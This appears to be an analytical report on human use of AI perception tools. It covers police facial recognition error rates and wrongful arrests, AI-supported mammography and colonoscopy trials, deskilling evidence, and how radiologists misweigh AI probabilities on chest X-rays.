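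Western Australia ran a trial of this kind from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or near marked police vehicles. The final figures come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, and the interim ones from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. For comparison with Britain, Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* covers 38 deployments in Essex, and its *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* covers South Wales, including the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff.

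| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of scans | Wrong, as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, 2023 to early 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Cardiff, 2017 final | not given | 2,632 | 2,554 | not given | 97% |

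The Western Australian police publicise the 0.00065% figure, which means that about one scan in 153,000 produces a wrong alert. That figure is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the van. But a person whom an officer has stopped is already one of the 292, and the relevant figure for them is that about one alert in 32 was wrong. Officers should also have this figure in mind as they approach someone. The error rate per scan shows little about how reliable the alerts are, because even if all 292 had been wrong, the police could still have reported an error rate of about 0.02%.

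One alert in 32 is a good result for a system searching crowds for rare faces, and far better than Cardiff's. Better software and stricter thresholds probably explain most of the improvement. As at the border, nobody knows how many people the system missed.

According to the police, the errors in Western Australia also did little harm. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes Commissioner Col Blanch as saying that each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation and some questions, but no arrests or complaints. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects that the real error rate depends on how many of the 122 people arrested are convicted. This seems to confuse identity with guilt, because a court can acquit someone the software identified correctly.

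A quick check is useful only if officers accept the result. In 2023 a casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a photo driving licence. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the police officer arrested him anyway and suspected that he had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

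### Rules about what must support an arrest

The most common safeguard is a policy that a match is only an "investigative lead". Jacksonville Beach had such a policy when its police arrested Dillon. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, seems to understand this principle. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* quotes him saying that he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face-recognition hit as probable cause, but his officers then arrested Richardson.

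These policies fail partly because officers ignore them and partly because they rarely specify what an officer needs besides a match. The ACLU points out that the Jacksonville Beach policy didn't state what evidence should corroborate a match, how to build a line-up after a search, or what to tell the judge. Without such guidance, an officer can treat a line-up as the required corroboration.

Fargo's temporary rules after the Lipps case mainly restrict who can run face searches. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), only the criminal investigation division may use the technology, a commander must approve and track each use, and only state or federal bodies may run the search. These rules would have blocked the West Fargo match. But a state-run search can also return a lookalike, and the reported rules don't set out what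 evidence is then needed for an arrest.

Detroit has rules to address this problem. Its police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match and a line-up, and held him for about 30 hours. Under the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, as Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* summarises it, police may not base a line-up on a match alone, or seek a warrant based only on a match and the resulting line-up. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence and get a supervisor's review. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes a test that any department could use, which is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and see what evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Richardson's case, none of the evidence that the sheriff's office has specified would remain.

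Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search and a line-up in which the victim picked her photograph. A federal judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge said Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

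A Kentucky case had the opposite outcome on 6 November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent two weeks in custody after a detective in the city of Florence linked him to a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective said in a sworn statement that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools" and did not mention face recognition. A grand jury indicted Osorio, but prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

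Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end Osorio's lawsuit, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He compared unquestioning trust in the software to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he accepted that the software is probably more reliable. He also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

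The ruling is important but narrow. At this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. The detective, who denies wrongdoing, could still win immunity once both sides have produced their evidence. The ruling also concerns a match with no corroboration. If an officer adds a line-up, the case is more like Woodruff's, so Detroit's rule gives more protection than the ruling does against what happened to Richardson.

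### What police gain and what nobody has counted

The best evidence for police use of face recognition comes from live scanning. Britain's Home Office links it to 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. In Western Australia, 36 of the first 79 arrests involved outstanding warrants, one of them unserved for 426 days. The figures don't show how many of these people the police would have found without scanning, or at what cost. South Wales Police spent more than £3.5 million on live scanning over about seven years and made 93 arrests with it, or roughly £38,000 per arrest.

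The published evidence is weaker for searches to identify unknown suspects. British police run more than 25,000 of these a month on their national database, so they evidently find the tool useful, but that figure doesn't measure how often it gives them the right name. A search can clearly help a detective who has no other lead, provided she treats the name like an anonymous tip and then looks for evidence.

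Civil-liberties groups object to live scanning even when it is accurate. Sarah Schwartz of Australia's Human Rights Law Centre questions whether scanning more than a million faces is proportionate in a democracy, and worries especially about its use at protests. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calculates that the number of scans equalled about 45% of the state's population, though one commuter could have been scanned many times. The police say they immediately delete the data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert. But the state's information commissioner had no formal part in consultations or the trial's design (OIC WA, 2026). European law restricts live scanning by police, and the ACLU says at least twenty US jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition altogether.

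Neither side can say how often face searches lead to wrongful arrests. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in* reports that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, counts at least 16 known cases in the United States. Her count covers only cases that became public, which can take years. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. An ACLU lawyer says that some officers deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, in which case a defendant may never learn of the search. The number of searches is also mostly unknown, so the 16 cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

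The known cases may also be unusual in how easily the suspects could prove their innocence. Lipps, Richardson and Osorio all had records that placed them in another state. An innocent person who had spent the day at home alone, a few streets from the crime, would have found it much harder to get the charges dropped.

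## AI readers in breast and bowel cancer screening

Cancer screening programmes can count most of their misses, because an overlooked tumour usually grows until it causes symptoms, and a cancer registry then records the diagnosis. No such count is possible for the impostors or wanted people that a face-matching system misses. Screening is therefore a good place to find out what happens to patients when experts work with a perception tool.

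Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists read each examination. European guidelines recommend this practice, called double reading. Either radiologist can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. Two readers catch cancers that one would miss, but they spend most of their time on healthy women, because Swedish screening finds cancer in about 5 women per 1,000. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week while programmes struggle to find enough radiologists.

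### How the MASAI trial used AI

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over much of the second reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the workflow:

1. Software called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The trial used settings that should put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
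2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. In the trial, 7.2% scored 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above the software also marks suspicious areas, but the marks stay hidden until the radiologist turns them on at the end of the reading.
4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. For roughly the riskiest 1%, the instruction was to recall unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

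The score is therefore both a triage tool and a first opinion, while the marks work like a second reader. Showing the score first encourages anchoring, but Hernström and colleagues did so deliberately. They wanted radiologists to know how common cancer was among examinations with that score, so that they would recall women in the high-risk group more readily and women in the low-risk group less readily. But when a cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the examination, and that radiologist has already seen a reassuring number.

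The radiologists still often disagreed with the software, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in the riskiest group despite the instruction. Recalling all of them would have brought back about 400 more women, in addition to the 1,110 who returned. A radiologist might also have to justify each dismissal if cancer appeared later.

### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard reading. The women were assigned after their mammograms and didn't know which group they were in. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. The software failed to analyse the examinations of 342 women, so two radiologists read each of these in the usual way.

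*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the final results on interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines both reports with the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

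| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

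With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 25.5% to 30.5%. The 44.2% reduction is in the number of readings, so it may overstate the time saved if each reading takes longer with AI.

The trial tested the scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The workflow probably mattered too. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, added AI in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. In the Swedish study, the software sent suspicious cases straight to a consensus meeting. Hernström and colleagues suggest their larger gain may come from giving radiologists the scores and marks while they read, although the studies also used different software.

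### Non-inferiority and the "12% reduction"

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, whereas most trials test whether it is better. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as saving radiologists' time, because it then only has to be about as good as the old one.

MASAI compared interval cancer rates with a ratio:

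R = interval cancer rate with AI / interval cancer rate with double reading

The margin was 20%, so the AI workflow would count as non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for R, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, lay below 1.20. Showing that the workflow reduced interval cancers would have required the whole interval to lie below 1.00. R was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the workflow was non-inferior, fairly narrowly, but was not shown to reduce interval cancers.

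News reports described the ratio of 0.88 as a "12% reduction". ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI-supported mammography reduces the rate of diagnoses in the following years by 12%. Lund University more carefully states that there were 12% fewer interval cancers, which is true of the counts. But the difference is 11 women out of more than 100,000, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about 62 fewer to about 32 more per 100,000 women screened.

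The same caution applies to the finding that the AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types. This finding is based on 43 cases against 59, and Gommers and colleagues present it as a description of the data. The trial did establish that the AI workflow, with one radiologist reading most examinations, is unlikely to miss many more cancers than two radiologists do.

### Why the trial could follow women to an outcome

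Interval cancers are rare, so the trial needed about 100,000 participants, but a screening programme sees that many women in under two years. The same narrow question applies to each of them. Follow-up also took only two years, after which the researchers could look up diagnoses in Sweden's cancer registry.

The registry also reduces the problem of selective labels, in which a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether it was right. A woman whose mammogram looks clear gets no biopsy, but if she had a fast-growing cancer, it would probably appear in the registry within two years, whatever the software and the radiologist had decided. A registry can't do the same for a choice between two drugs, because it can't show how a patient would have fared on the drug she didn't take.

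An interval cancer matters to the woman who has it, but screening ultimately aims to prevent deaths from breast cancer. A study would need far more women and many more years to show a reduction in those deaths.

### Whether the extra cancers needed finding

Screening can harm women through overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble and then treating it. The improved sensitivity figure doesn't rule this out. The researchers calculated it as

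sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group, the figure is 338 / 420, or 80.5%. Finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by closer to 76. Chance affects both numbers, but most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light more than two years later, or never. Early detection may save lives if the cancer would have come to light later, but only leads to unnecessary treatment if it never would have.

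The evidence on the types of cancer detected is mixed. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI did not increase the detection of low-grade in situ cancers, which are abnormal cells still confined to where they began and a common source of overdiagnosis. AI also led to the detection of 21 additional invasive cancers of types with a poorer prognosis. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that tends to grow most slowly.

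If AI mostly found dangerous cancers sooner, the number detected in the standard group should catch up in the next screening round, as its remaining cancers become visible. If the gap persists over several rounds, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

It is also uncertain how well the result transfers to other countries. MASAI used one brand of mammography machine and one AI system, and all but two of its radiologists had more than five years of screening experience. They recalled about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity.

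Results from elsewhere are encouraging but come from weaker designs. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI in Denmark, and was 6.7 with AI against 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That review pooled the Korean and MASAI results with those of a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists, but it advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. For example, a programme that already uses single reading has no second reading for AI to replace.

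### AI that marks polyps during a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera out. The aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video live and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, though not every polyp is an adenoma.

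A mammogram is complete before anyone reads it, but an endoscopist creates the images during the examination. The software can't mark a polyp behind a fold that she never looked behind. If working with AI changes how carefully she searches, it also changes the images the software analyzes.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

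It is less clear whether this gain prevents cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra finds are tiny adenomas, that doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, AI did not significantly raise the detection rate, and doctors found similar numbers of advanced adenomas with and without it. Many trials have tested colonoscopy AI, but none has followed patients as far as MASAI did.

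### The Polish study of unaided performance

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how endoscopists perform on days when the AI is off. They used records from four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-marking system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

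The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give staff time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After its introduction, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In the 734 colonoscopies with AI in the later period, the rate was 25.3%, which was better than the unaided rate in the same period but no better than the rate before AI.

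Many people read this as evidence of deskilling. The study can't establish that, for several reasons:

- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully.
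- The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- The records did not include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether they had started to hurry.
- The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the fall mostly concerned less dangerous growths.

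Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the first three points, but argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months simply with time. This is reasonable, but by the same reasoning the doctors are unlikely to have lost a skill they had practised for decades. If AI did cause the fall, a change in attention seems more plausible. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

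van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable reading. They call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This could happen, but the Polish study contains no measurement of those other parts, and a lower detection rate is hardly evidence that patients benefited from the exchange. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

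### What later studies found

The most direct follow-up comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

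Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the shares before AI and after its removal did not differ significantly. For the six experienced doctors, the shares were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, again with no significant change. So the study found neither deskilling nor lasting learning.

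This doesn't refute the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the third phase, while the Polish ones were still switching between AI days and ordinary days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their study could also have missed a moderate fall, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a drop of about five percentage points. And it left out small polyps, where most of the Polish decline may have occurred.

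A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), looked at doctors who kept using AI. It compared 4,712 patients at a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors may have improved with practice in that time, which could have hidden a small decline.

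*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, raises a different worry. It notes that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. It suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But a visible cancer is hard to overlook, and patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so differences between the patients seem at least as likely an explanation.

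The evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. The evidence that doctors perform worse unaided while they alternate between working with and without AI is slightly stronger, but it comes from one study with serious confounding.

### Effects that build up with use

After AI was introduced at the Polish centres, the detection rate was 25.3% on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. A researcher who compared only these rates might conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, but the rate before AI was introduced was 28.4%, which is 3.1 points higher than the rate with AI. If exposure to AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the group without AI no longer represents normal practice, and the comparison overstates the tool's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues think this may have inflated the benefits reported in randomised trials of colonoscopy AI.

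*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes measuring four effects instead of one. The last column applies the paper's definitions to the Polish figures, on the generous assumption that AI caused all of the change. The definitions fit only approximately, because the Polish doctors had AI on some days and not others.

| Effect | What it compares | Polish figures |
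|---|---|---|
| Global | AI on every case so far, against never having had AI | 25.3% − 28.4% = −3.1 points |
| Immediate | AI for the first time today, against never having had it | Not measured |
| Habituation | AI on every case so far, against AI for the first time today | Not measured |
| Skilling | AI on every earlier case but not today, against never having had it | 22.4% − 28.4% = −6.0 points |

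The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Simply comparing AI days with ordinary days gives the global effect minus the skilling effect, here −3.1 − (−6.0) = +2.9. This equals the global effect only when the skilling effect is zero.

Knowing the separate effects also helps a hospital decide what to do. If a tool helps at first but the benefit shrinks, doctors may have begun to accept its errors or ignore its warnings, and further training could address either. If it does harm at first and then helps, doctors should practise on old cases before using it on patients. The Polish study can't distinguish these patterns, partly because it left out the first 100 procedures at each centre.

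Many trials decide by chance, case by case, whether the professional sees the AI's output. This causes a problem even if nobody's unaided skill changes. Imagine a tool that is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and doctors who gradually come to agree with it more often, by up to 20 percentage points if they see it on every case. In a trial that shows it on half of the cases, they develop only half of that habit, so they agree with it 10 points less than they would in normal use. Each extra point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, so the trial understates the tool's benefit by 8 points. In symbols, the long-run error in the estimate is

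−(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

where p is the share of cases with AI, μ is the tool's accuracy and β is the growth in agreement under full exposure. If doctors instead grow tired of false alarms and stop listening, the error has the opposite sign and the trial makes the tool look too good.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomises professionals instead of cases. Some professionals have the AI throughout, some never have it, and the others either gain it or lose it at staggered times. Researchers can then measure the skilling effect directly by comparing people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. Because the comparison is made within the same week, an event such as the suspension of Poland's screening programme would affect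 both groups.

The design's main drawback is the number of professionals it needs. A trial with five time points has ten schedules, so it needs at least ten professionals, and in practice many more. In one set of simulations with moderate habit formation, the design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only when it had more than about 830 professionals. MASAI had 16 radiologists and the Polish study had 19 endoscopists. A small trial could still use the design to look for deskilling, but its estimates would be rough. Colleagues also talk to one another about a tool, so a trial may have to randomise whole hospitals. The method assumes that the tool stays the same during the trial and gives a single recommendation, so it doesn't directly fit language models.

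The issue applies to MASAI too, because its radiologists alternated between reading with and without AI. After the first 80,000 women, the detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. By subtraction, the rates among the remaining 26,000 or so women were about 7.2 and 4.5. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the benefit grew because radiologists learned to use the system and trusted it more. But part of the widening gap came from a lower detection rate in the group without AI. That drop amounts to only about eight cancers, which chance could easily produce, so it is not evidence of deskilling. The MASAI workflow may even protect against deskilling, because radiologists search each image themselves before turning on the AI's marks, whereas the boxes in a colonoscopy appear while the doctor is still looking.

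Hospitals that can't run a large trial can at least keep separate records of how their doctors perform with and without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, along with regular practice with the system off. The records need to start before the hospital introduces AI to be useful.

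## Why radiologists gained little from accurate AI advice

Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial found more cancers with AI support. In a large experiment with chest X-rays, however, AI advice didn't make radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them and they took its advice into account. The experiment recorded the probabilities they gave with and without the AI, which help explain why they didn't benefit.

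### The chest X-ray experiment

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists read the X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. They estimated the probability of each possible finding, such as a cloudy patch in the lung. Unless they had ruled a finding out, they also said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

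All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probability for each finding, and whether they saw the patient's history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and its predictions used only the patient's X-ray. The radiologists knew this. Before starting, they also read about the AI's past performance and looked at 50 sample cases with its output.

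The researchers used three designs. In one, 159 radiologists read a different set of patients in each of the four conditions. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two designs show how each radiologist's assessment of the same patient changed.

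The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, who read every case with its history. They counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%. They used a panel because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose X-rays look suspicious.

The table shows the average distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict for the two main findings, so lower numbers are better. For example, a radiologist who says 30% when the panel says the finding is present is 0.70 away.

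| What the radiologist saw | Average distance from the panel |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 |
| X-ray, AI and history | 0.221 |

The history reduced the error by 4%. The AI made no significant difference, with or without the history, although the radiologists could have gained from it. On the ranking measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's output with an unaided radiologist's assessment scored 0.88.

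The AI's lead over the radiologists depends partly on using the panel as the standard. When the researchers instead used the average view of the other participants, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. But the finding that radiologists gained little from the AI is more robust. In six alternative analyses, the AI's effect on error ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019.

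*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same data using yes-or-no accuracy on 15 findings. Radiologists were right 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it. These figures look high because most findings are absent in most patients, so a radiologist who rarely reports anything would also score well.

### How to combine two judgments

Seeing the AI's probabilities led the radiologists to move their own about 18% closer to the AI's. We can see why this didn't help by working out how far they should have moved.

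Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees something on the X-ray that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. This multiplies the odds by 4, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI then gives an output that is six times as common in ill patients. There are two extreme possibilities:

- If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, both multipliers apply. The odds become 24 to 9, or about 73%.
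- If the AI's evidence already contains everything the radiologist saw, the 4 is part of the 6. The odds are 6 to 9, or 40%.

In general,

odds after both = prior odds × L(radiologist) × L(AI, given what the radiologist saw)

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a piece of evidence is in ill patients than in healthy ones. The last term is this ratio among only those patients who would have given the radiologist the same impression. It is 6 in the independent case, but only 6 / 4 = 1.5 when the AI's evidence contains the radiologist's. Both look at the same X-ray, so the right number usually lies between 1.5 and 6.

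### The two errors

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists actually combined the evidence, using the equation

log(reported odds) = b × log(L(AI)) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI and d is the weight on the radiologist's own assessment. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b = d = 1 and would use the AI's likelihood ratio given what they had seen themselves. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists under-relied on the AI, giving it far too little weight. The equation also fitted the data best when it used the AI's likelihood ratio on its own, as if the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's. This means radiologists double-counted what they and the AI had both seen.

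Putting the numbers from the example into this equation gives 44%. If the AI's evidence already includes the radiologist's, the right answer is 40%, so the two errors almost cancel. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the right answer is 73%, and the radiologist has failed to use most of the AI's evidence.

Under-reliance alone can't make decisions worse, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes her decision only when the evidence justifies it. Double-counting can do harm because it can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's evidence again includes all of hers, but this time it multiplies the odds by only 3, so the AI reports 25%. She should lower her estimate from 31% to 25%, since the AI's figure already accounts for everything she saw. But 25% is well above the 10% base rate, so she treats it as additional evidence of disease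 and, with the estimated weights, raises her estimate to 39%.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the actual readings by whether double-counting should have caused trouble:

| What double-counting should do | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move the radiologist in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |

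Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about +0.002. The average effect is nearly zero because smaller harms in three quarters of readings almost cancel a large benefit in the other quarter. The AI helped most when it was confident that a finding was absent. It did harm when the probability it gave was in the middle range, and when the radiologist had already been confident that the finding was absent.

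The estimated equation is an interpretation of the data, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. But the harm from uncertain AI outputs appears directly in the experimental comparison, and under-reliance alone would not produce it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people also gave the AI too little weight in an experiment with qualitative AI recommendations.

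In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled how the effect of double-counting changes as AI improves. If the expert and the AI share little evidence, the AI helps even an expert who double-counts the shared evidence. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always the expert alone or the AI alone. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a hospital should ask both how accurate a tool is and what evidence the tool uses that the doctors don't already have.

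Results also varied among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI. Martin found larger gains among those who were less accurate without it and those whose confidence better matched their accuracy. These differences were about 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation, respectively, which is too small and uncertain to be a basis for deciding who should get the tool.

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support became more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The study had only 11 radiologists, but it suggests that people can sometimes learn more from an AI's output than the chest X-ray readers did.

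### Assigning each case to a person or to the AI

If radiologists use the AI's probabilities badly, a hospital could stop showing them and use them to decide who handles each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy by choosing, for each level of the AI's probability, the option that minimises

m × V + C

where V is the expected loss from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, m is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars, and C is the cost of the reader's time. They set C at $10 for a radiologist, with or without AI, and at zero for the AI alone. Showing radiologists the AI's output saved no time. It slowed them down by about 4%.

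The best policy rarely paired radiologists with the AI. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its output. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its output. For cloudy patches in the lung, the AI should handle almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Compared with radiologists reading every case alone, the most accurate version of this policy made better decisions and saved $4.90 of reading time per case.

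If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, the recommendation would change, and most of the work above $100 should go to radiologists with AI. The radiologists in the experiment got no feedback on their results, so it doesn't show whether training would teach them to do this.

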